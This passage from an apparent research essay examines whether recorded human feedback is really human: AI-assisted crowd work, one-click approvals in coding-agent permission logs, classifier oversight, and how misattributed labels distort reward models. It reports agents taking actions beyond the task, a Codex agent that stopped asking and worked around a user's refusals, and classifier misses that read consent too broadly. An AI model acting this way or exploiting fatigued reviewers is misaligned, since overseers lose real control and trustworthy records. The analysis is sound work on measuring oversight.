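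These tests may miss the best agents. One expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed the ones it attempted, but each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so this kind of fraud loses money on surveys. It could be profitable with cheaper models or in annotation work that pays much better. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so the very high rates found there matter mainly for data already collected on the platform.

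### What this says about preference clicks

The labels that AI companies use as preference data come from paid annotators, often contractors in managed systems, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. No published study seems to have measured how often these annotators consult a model. The closest evidence again comes from Prolific, where ChatGPT supplied a choice, a rating or another fixed-type answer in 52.6% of the assisted submissions (about 0.5% of all submissions). It supplied something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or an evaluation, in 55.1% of the assisted submissions.

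Crowd workers do sometimes let a model choose for them, but we can't assume the 0.5% figure also applies to preference labelling. People who compare long answers all day have different pay, supervision and reasons to cut corners, and it isn't clear whether these differences make them more or less likely to use a model.

The free-text studies help even less with estimating AI use in comparisons, because a worker who doesn't want to compare two replies can just pick one, without needing a model as they would to avoid writing 100 words. Xu and Malkin found a hint of this. Suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly 67.4% of the time, against 90.9% for everyone else, although all three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Most likely, these people used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through the rest. But comparing two long technical replies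 properly is hard work, and an annotator who wants to look competent may well use a model rather than guess.

Model use is also harder to detect when annotators choose between replies than when they write text. An annotator can ask a chatbot which of two replies is better and select that one, which leaves no text for a detector to examine. Prolific's own AI detector covers only open-ended questions. A model's choice looks the same in the data as a careless one, but it may affect a reward model differently because a model's choices can lean consistently in one direction.

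### Labels that a model fills in first

An annotator can also submit a model's label without opening a chatbot, because many annotation tools suggest labels to save time. Annotators are allowed to accept these suggestions, but if the tool stores only the final label and the annotator's name, a suggestion accepted with one click looks the same as a label the annotator worked out from scratch.

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to mark the medical concepts in patients' notes and match each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In some of the notes, a tool had already marked and labelled part of the text. The clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions, but the median clinician also accepted 17% of the wrong labels. Individual rates for wrong labels ranged from 8% to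 58% and had no clear relation to skill. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance.

The suggestions also led clinicians to miss more of the harder concepts that the tool had left unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions found a median of 58% of these concepts, compared with 74% for those without. All of them believed that the suggestions had made these concepts easier to mark. Checking each accepted label wouldn't reveal this effect, because the errors are missing labels. The tool saved whether each annotation was manual or suggested, so a later user could separate the two as long as that field was kept.

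In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected AI labels in a task with objective answers also tended slightly to leave errors in place, which saved them work. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they let fewer errors through. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

The effect is stronger when several answers are reasonable. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations in subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a model's suggestions followed them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. They were no faster than the others but felt more confident. Language models scored against these labels appeared to perform better, partly because the labels had moved towards the models' answers.

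### When a good answer is bad data

Whether this does harm depends on the purpose of the task. Some tasks are meant to produce a correct answer, such as the right medical code for a cough. If the code is right, it makes little difference to the patient's record whether a person or a model chose it, and anyone with the expertise can check it. Suggestions even slightly raised the total number of concepts the clinicians labelled correctly. Other tasks are meant to record the person's own view or behaviour, so the answer can be checked only against that person. A model's answer to such a task may be sensible and well argued, but it is not what that person thinks.

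The summarisation task from 2023 was originally designed to study how information gets lost as people retell a message to one another. On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept 40.1% of the important keywords, while the human ones kept 31.2%. A doctor who needed a summary would prefer the ones attributed to models, but a researcher who took them for human work would underestimate how much information people lose.

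Models' answers also tend to resemble each other more than people's do. When Xu and Malkin asked what drone operators should do with people's data, the suspected AI answers covered a median of four themes, compared with one for the others, yet were more alike. They were also less likely to ask for the data to be deleted (11.1% against 29.6%). A company that based its privacy policy on the AI answers would have a longer list of demands but would underrate deletion, the demand that people made most often relative to the models.

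Removing suspected AI answers can also distort survey results. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Mechanical Turk respondents gave a much higher average rating than people tested in person (2.33 against 0.86), but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded everyone who had failed a test for AI use. They take this as a sign that AI answers had inflated the average. But some of the excluded respondents may use AI for surveys and sincerely see nothing wrong with it, in which case excluding them removed real opinions.

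Preference data contain both kinds of task. Some comparisons have a correct answer, such as which of two proofs is valid, and a good model may judge these better than a tired annotator. Others depend on the reader, such as which of two condolence letters is more comforting. Suppose that 60% of people prefer letter A and 40% prefer letter B, and that a model always picks A. If the model supplies a fifth of the labels, A's measured share rises to 68%. Each of the model's labels is defensible because most people would agree with it, but together they make the minority look smaller than it is.

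## What does a recorded approval show about human oversight?

An annotator who compares two replies is at least supposed to think about them. A developer whose agent asks for permission to run a command usually wants to get on with the task. The log may look the same whether the developer studied the command, barely glanced at it or never saw it, because all of these events can count as "approved":

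- A person reads the request, works out what the command would do and agrees to it.
- A person clicks yes out of habit.
- A standing rule, which a person set up once, lets through a whole class of commands.
- A classifier (here, a model that judges whether an action is safe) lets the command through without asking anyone.

Some logs partly show where an approval came from. Claude Code's "source" field distinguishes a user's click from a rule, but none of the six values Anthropic lists for it is specific to a classifier. OpenAI's Codex records only "config" or "user" as the source of a decision, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Neither field shows whether the user considered the action or approved it out of habit.

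### How often people say yes

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Until then, Claude Code asked users for permission by default. In auto mode, a classifier checks the riskier actions instead. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

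Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, and if 97 in 100 are, a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97%. The contrast with plans is better evidence, but it doesn't measure attention alone, because a plan is easier to read than a shell command and someone who rejects a plan may only want a detail changed.

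Many users have also turned off some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers the two nearly equivalent, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the permission prompts.

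*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A person may therefore have thoroughly reviewed a pull request even though nobody looked at the commands the agent ran to produce it.

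Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many incidents they hear about and how many requests they approve.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, put similar questions to 107 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that close reading defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in surveys like these, so the true share who read carefully may be lower.

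### One dangerous command in the middle of a session

To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands actually ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

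The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. People caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they didn't make up for what it missed.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, a decline usually called approval fatigue. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

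The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. This probably made them less careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different people at different points, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product in a post that promoted it. These problems probably don't account for a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often engineers would stop such a command on their own production systems.

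Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

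### Why even a fresh reviewer misses things

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Their behavior resembles that of people in experiments who fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose. The prompts are probably part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which tells the user less than a plan or a view of the changed lines would.

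A command can also look harmless and do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code the file contains. The paper counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Even a full description of an action may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, whether it is safe to upload a file can depend on what the agent put in it ten steps earlier.

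People supervise agents better when approval prompts are clearer and fewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is rough because the actions were of a different kind, but it suggests that approval prompts can work better than they did for those testers.

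Asking for approval less often might let fewer dangerous actions through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of prompts and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 prompts, the reviewer and the system together let through 57% of dangerous actions when every action went to the reviewer, and 42% when only 64% of actions did. Turan makes clear that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The tester study supports the assumption that reviewers get worse, but not that they start out perfect. If people stop 17% of dangerous commands when fresh and 5% when tired, showing them fewer prompts of the same kind could raise the share they stop by at most 12 percentage points.

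### What the label "approved" teaches

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and the reviewer approves all the safe ones. The 1% is invented, but the catch rates come from Anthropic's study:

| Who reviews | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous share of what is approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 100 | 1.00% |
| A tester after 50 or more prompts | 5 of 100 | 0.95% |
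| An average tester | 14 of 100 | 0.86% |
| The classifier | 89 of 100 | 0.11% |

An average tester's approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.86%, so it carries almost no information about safety. Approval from a reviewer as good as the classifier would lower that chance ninefold. A record that contains only the word "approved" doesn't show which kind of reviewer gave it. Rejections are much more informative, and in this example every rejected command is dangerous. In practice, people also reject commands for other reasons, such as not fitting the task.

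A safety classifier trained on these approvals would learn to predict whether people click "approve". The testers approved 910 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, so a model that reproduced their most common answer would approve them all. If careless clicks fell at random, they would weaken the signal without destroying it, since people would still approve dangerous commands somewhat less often than safe ones. Careless clicks that follow a pattern are worse because, for example, if people approve long commands they can't read, the model learns that unreadable commands are acceptable. No study seems to have measured either effect in a safety classifier, so this is an inference from the tester study and from how such training works.

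At least one prototype learns from approvals. The coding agent in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) adjusts how often it asks for permission, using a small statistical model that updates after each approval or denial. It treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. An average Claude Code user, with an approval rate of 93% or 97%, would pass that threshold whatever the reason for the approvals. The agent also takes into account how carefully the developer reviews changes, which may help, but Shukla and colleagues tested it only with synthetic decisions. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals shouldn't by themselves count as a wish for the same decision in future.

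Yan's experiment supports that caution. Participants answered questions about example actions before the simulated day began, and some of them then set rules for when the agent should ask. On 56 occasions, the agent asked one of these people to approve an overreaching action that the same person had earlier said it should never take. They approved it 24 times. The context may have changed their minds, or approving may have been easier than refusing. A log that stores only the approval would lead readers to assume the first explanation.

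Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem could reinforce itself. If developers train agents to win approval, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. People then check even less. The paper does not measure this effect, but the decline in the tester study makes the first step of the argument more plausible.

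Auto mode's classifier avoids the most direct version of this problem because it is a language model that applies written criteria to each action, but approvals can still lead it to the wrong decision. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said, or the user's approval of a similar action, as consent. The sample is small, but it is direct evidence that a safety system can interpret an approval too broadly.

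The 52 actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Using refusals as labels makes sense because they are rarer and more informative than approvals. But a test set built this way leaves out dangerous actions that everyone missed, and the classifier may miss those more often than the actions in the test set.

### When a classifier gives the approval

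The evidence that automation can provide better oversight than approval prompts is fairly strong for obviously dangerous commands but much weaker for ambiguous ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 prompts where the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk wasn't. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier.

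That test used a version from the spring, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. There is no figure for how people would do on the same prompts. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who already checks every action. Auto mode should be compared with what people actually do, but better prompts could also help people do better. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only frequent prompts or a model reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

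The other reading is that automation makes it more important to log who decided. Both readings can be true, because a classifier can make the work safer while making the record harder to interpret. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Someone who counted "accept" entries before and after the change would be comparing clicks with a mixture of rules and model decisions. If they treated every entry as a human decision, it would look as if people were supervising the agent as closely as before.

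Auto mode also changes which actions people review. It goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, so people now see a higher proportion of difficult cases. If their approval rate falls, they haven't necessarily become more careful.

### When the human part is nominal

Organisations have reasons to count such approvals as human oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in their paper *Humanwashing* for language that makes an AI system sound safer by mentioning a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human does. They note that European data protection law reserves some rights for people affected by decisions based "solely on automated processing". A company that can point to a human approval may therefore avoid some duties, even if the person contributed nothing. The UK's data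 protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues find that developers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

*Humanwashing* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how common the practice is, but it offers a useful test, which is to ask what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. In Anthropic's tester study, adding a person to the classifier would have stopped 6 more commands out of 1,053. A company with results like these could truthfully claim that a human had approved every action, but the human would have added very little protection.

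Adding a person can make decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks and tended to occur where the AI was already better than the people. If people can overrule a classifier that is better than they are, some of their corrections will be mistakes.

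### What makes a review meaningful

Reviewers seem to do better when they have something concrete to inspect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who looked at diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. This is only a correlation, and most other review habits made no measurable difference. But the finding fits the high rejection rate for plans and the better results with Yan's plain-language prompts.

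Oversight also requires that a refusal change what the agent does. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A log of that session would show the interviewee exercising control, though it is unclear how much they had.

People's sense of control over an agent is weak evidence that they actually control it. Participants in Yan's experiment reported feeling highly in control under all three permission systems, including one that relied on rules they set in advance and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions.

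Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of review. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did once with each tester. It can also check whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, or ask reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the agent's. A log would need extra fields to store this information with each approval. A measured catch rate would help show how reliable the organisation's approvals are, which a count of clicks can't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who know about the planted errors may also learn to look mainly for those.

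## What does a reward model learn from mislabelled preferences?

Most preference data contain no planted errors, so a developer training a reward model usually has to accept the recorded choices as accurate. The model's learned scores depend on how often each reply won, regardless of whether a person or an agent made the choices.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into scores. Each reply has a reward *r*, and the chance that someone prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

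P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Rearranged, this gives:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *r*A − *r*B

The left side is called the log-odds. If people choose A half the time, the log-odds are 0 and both replies have the same reward. If they choose A 60% of the time, A's reward is 0.41 higher than B's. At 90% it is 2.20 higher, and at 40% it is 0.41 lower.

The reward model assigns a probability to each recorded choice and receives a larger penalty the lower that probability is. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty. With plenty of labels for a pair of replies and complete freedom to set the scores, the score gap that minimises the penalty equals the log-odds of the recorded rate. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives this result for data with wrong labels, where the learned gap follows the noisy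 rate rather than the true one. The derivation is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the choices without a separate reward model, but the formula is the same.

### Mixing in a model's choices

Suppose that a share *e* of the labels recorded as human really came from a model. People choose A at a rate *h*, and the model chooses it at a rate *m*. The recorded rate *q* is then a weighted average:

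*q* = (1 − *e*) × *h* + *e* × *m*

If people choose A over B 40% of the time, the model chooses A 90% of the time, and 30% of the labels are the model's, then the recorded rate for A is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%. The reward model learns that A is better, although most people prefer B.

| Where 30% of the labels came from | Recorded rate for A | Learned reward of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| People, like the rest | 40% | −0.41 |
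| A model that picks A 90% of the time | 55% | +0.20 |
| Coin flips | 43% | −0.28 |

In this example, the recorded rate reaches 50% when the model supplies a fifth of the labels, and any larger share reverses the preference. Coin flips weaken the preference but can't reverse it, because mixing 40% with 50% always gives less than 50%. A reversal requires a model that tends to pick the minority's choice. When the model picks the majority's choice, as with the two condolence letters, the labels exaggerate the preference, and the learned gap between the letters nearly doubles, from 0.41 to 0.75.

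The practical effect depends heavily on *e*. ChatGPT supplied a fixed-type answer in about 0.5% of the Prolific submissions. At that share, the same model could reverse only pairs where at least 49.8% of people chose A, which are nearly tied. At the one-third share estimated for written summaries in 2023, it would reverse any pair where more than 30% of people chose A.

A developer who knows *e* and *m* can solve the equation for the human rate:

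*h* = (*q* − *e* × *m*) / (1 − *e*) = (0.55 − 0.27) / 0.7 = 0.40

A developer who knows which model produced the labels can estimate *m* fairly easily by giving that model the same pairs. The share *e* is harder to estimate. A developer who guessed 10% instead of 30% would get a human rate of 51% and still wrongly conclude that people prefer A. If every label included its provenance, the developer could leave out the model's labels and learn what people prefer.

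In most real datasets each pair has only one label, so nobody sees a rate of 55% for any one pair. The reward model has to generalise from similar pairs, so an agent's choices can affect the scores of replies that only people judged.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this kind of problem in general. It defines "hidden context" as anything that influences a label but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. It proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

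Under this rule, misattributed labels on one pair can reverse the ranking of another pair. Suppose people choose A over B 40% of the time, and choose both A and B over a third reply, C, 60% of the time. A's average win rate is 50% and B's is 60%. Now suppose a model supplies half the labels on the pairs that include C, always choosing A over C and C over B. The averages become 60% for A and 45% for B. A now ranks above B, although people made every direct comparison between the two and mostly chose B.

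The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each reply any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that real training has neither, so the Borda count only approximates what developers get. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose training the model to estimate a range of scores for each reply. A wide range can show a developer that two groups of labels conflict, but not which group came from humans.

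### Do models' choices lean in one direction?

The 90% in the example is invented, and it describes a model that differs from people by 50 percentage points. Researchers have mostly measured a narrower bias, namely whether a model judging replies favours its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. A model may rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

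Showing the models who had written each answer reduced the average lean by only 0.09 places, so they seem to be responding to something in the text. The models disagree with each other in a self-favouring pattern, but the study has no completed rankings by doctors, so it can't show how far each model is from expert opinion.

Models also favour replies from other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and never had a model judge its own replies. A family's replies got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from judges in other families. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for which reply human annotators preferred. Much of it may come from familiarity, since controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the effect by 61%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge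 Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports a similar bias in models that handle images as well as text, though GPT-4o showed relatively little.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the self-preference measured in earlier studies came from the judge's uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong is often also bad at judging answers to it, and may pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. When the researchers replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, the judge often chose that one too. This effect accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant after correcting for it.

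On one set of general instructions, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models had no remaining self-preference, while the three largest had an excess of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 percentage points, in order of increasing size. Ansari and colleagues use a different design that compares several judges on the same answer, so this criticism doesn't directly overturn their result. But a judge that repeats the misunderstanding behind its own answer would also look self-preferring in their study.

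A judge that is confused but not biased has the same effect as the coin flips in the example, and self-preference alone is too small to produce the reversal. If a model supplies 30% of the labels and favours related models by 6.7 points, the average in Awuni and colleagues' study, the recorded rate moves by 2 points. When both replies come from the same model, as they often do in preference data, a bias towards that model's style can't give either reply much advantage. Other biases may matter more. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places. Awuni and colleagues' judges chose the reply shown first 78% of the time, and reversing the order changed the winner in 55% of cases. If the order is random, this position bias mostly adds noise.

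### What wrong labels do to a trained reward model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) traces wrong labels from the annotators to the reward model, and then to the replies it picks. In the part with human annotators, 50 people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four pairs, the next page presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they chose it. Participants did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

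Some may have partly remembered their choice, because 69 of the explanations fitted the reply they had originally picked. The page also showed only one reply, which made the swap harder to notice. Still, the result suggests that asking annotators to confirm old labels is a poor way to find the ones they didn't make, since someone who can't recognise a swapped choice seconds later will probably not recognise a chatbot's choice in last month's records.

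Wu also tested whether AI judges would do better. Fifteen models each picked a reply, and Wu then told them in a neutral tone that they had picked the other one. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models relied on seeing their earlier reasoning to catch the mistake. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements with its reasoning in view and 51.7% without it. When Wu instead told the models that the other reply was much better and asked them to reconsider, they switched at a median rate of 91%. A chatbot may therefore simply agree with an annotator who mentions a preference while asking it for advice.

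Wu tested how wrong labels affect training by swapping some of the chosen and rejected replies in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected replies in an unaltered test set. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of test pairs where the chosen reply scores higher, fell much less. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

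The Bradley-Terry formula predicts something close to this. If people choose A 90% of the time and 16.3% of the labels are swapped, the recorded rate falls to 77% and the learned reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.21. The model still scores A higher, so its accuracy on that pair doesn't change.

Swapping labels changed the ranking of replies as well as reducing the margin between their scores. The smaller model trained with 10% of labels swapped disagreed with the clean version on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% swapped it disagreed on 20%. A smaller margin alone isn't necessarily harmful, since halving every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

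Swapping labels does about twice as much damage as randomising the same number, because a random label is still right about half the time. Swapping 16% of labels is like replacing 33% with coin flips, and swapping 33% is like replacing 65%. This helps explain why *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was nearly unharmed when a quarter of its labels were random, which is roughly equivalent to swapping an eighth of them. The study measured accuracy, which hardly changed in Wu's experiment either.

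Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. Wu also tried swapping 30% of the labels by picking only the clearest comparisons or only the closest ones. Swapping the clearest left the signal largely intact, while swapping the closest nearly destroyed it in both models. This is worrying because people probably ask a chatbot mostly about comparisons they find hard. But the experiment overstates the likely damage, because Wu reversed every label among the close calls, and a real chatbot would agree with people on many of them.

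Finally, Wu used the reward models to select replies, a method called best-of-N. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the reply it scored highest from a growing number of these candidates, and the clean reward model then scored the selected reply. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the replies, and with half of them swapped it was no better than picking at random. Yet every reward model gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

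Swapping half the labels leaves nothing to learn, so complete failure at that level was unavoidable. The steady rise in scores is more informative, because it shows that wrong labels can't be detected from a reward model's own scores.

Wu swapped labels at random in experiments with two small models. This only approximates the effect of model labels misattributed to people, because those errors would follow the model's biases. Larger reward models may tolerate more random error, but they may also learn a consistent bias more accurately. No published study seems to have trained a reward model on records known to attribute models' choices to people.

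### When everyone knows the labels come from a model

Developers also use AI feedback openly, and it often works well. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model picks the reply that fits them better. Developers then train a reward model on those choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers a reply with the probability that an AI does. In the mixing formula, this means the developer knows that *e* is 1.

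In the best-known comparison of AI and human feedback, Lee and colleagues found AI feedback as good or better for summaries and helpful dialogue, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) notes that the labelling model can provide useful feedback even when it is an exact copy of the model being trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that AI feedback is competitive "in some settings".

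Human labels are also far from perfect. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in the public dataset only 56% of the time, and the dataset's creators agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) found noisy preferences throughout the public datasets it examined, regardless of who or what had labelled them. So a hidden model label can be better than the human label it replaces. Suppose careful people would choose A 90% of the time, but hurried annotators choose it only 65% of the time and a model 85%. If the model secretly supplies 30% of the labels, the recorded rate rises from 65% to 71%, which is closer to the careful rate of 90%.

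*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. This understates the biases people share, but it identifies the main risk. Collecting more labels helps average out random errors, but labels from the same model repeat its bias.

When feedback is openly recorded as coming from an AI, a developer can check it for that bias. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a series of reward models, lists the models that labelled its data. These labelling models received nearly the same guidelines as human annotators, along with examples from a trusted set. If one of them turns out to overrate long answers, the developers know which labels to redo.

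Hidden AI labels also weaken the usual checks on quality. On a pair where people split 40 to 60, two independent annotators will agree about 52% of the time. If both ask the same chatbot and it gives them the same answer, they agree every time, and a developer who measures quality by agreement will rate these labels as the best in the dataset. Tests of AI judges against "human" labels have the same problem, because a judge will score higher if a similar model produced some of those labels.

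### Correcting for wrong labels in training

If labels are wrong at random and the developer knows how often, the correction is simple. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one such correction, robust DPO. With an error rate of 20%, training multiplies the penalty for each recorded choice by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the penalty for the opposite choice. Over many labels, the effects of the wrong ones cancel out. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information.

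In the earlier example, this correction moves the estimate further from the truth. The true share of people who prefer A is 40%, and the recorded share was 55%. A developer who assumed that 30% of the labels were coin flips would use an error rate of 15% and estimate the share at 57%.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, found a similar problem in practice. They swapped labels according to reply length, which created a bias towards shorter replies. When they swapped 20% or more of the labels, a method designed for noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO with no correction.

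Correcting a consistent lean requires some labels that are known to be right. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine a large set of AI-labelled pairs with a small set that people have labelled. Their main method, debiased DPO, works as follows:

1. Compute the usual training penalty on the large set, using the AI labels.
2. Have the same AI label the small set, so that each pair there has both an AI label and a human one.
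3. Compute the penalty on the small set with each kind of label. The difference estimates how far the AI labels distort training.
4. Subtract this difference from the penalty on the large set, and train on the result.

If the replies in the small set came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to pairs that resemble those in the large set. A second method, debiased IPO, estimates how often people would prefer one reply to another and subtracts the AI's average error from that estimate. The estimate does not rely on the Bradley-Terry formula.

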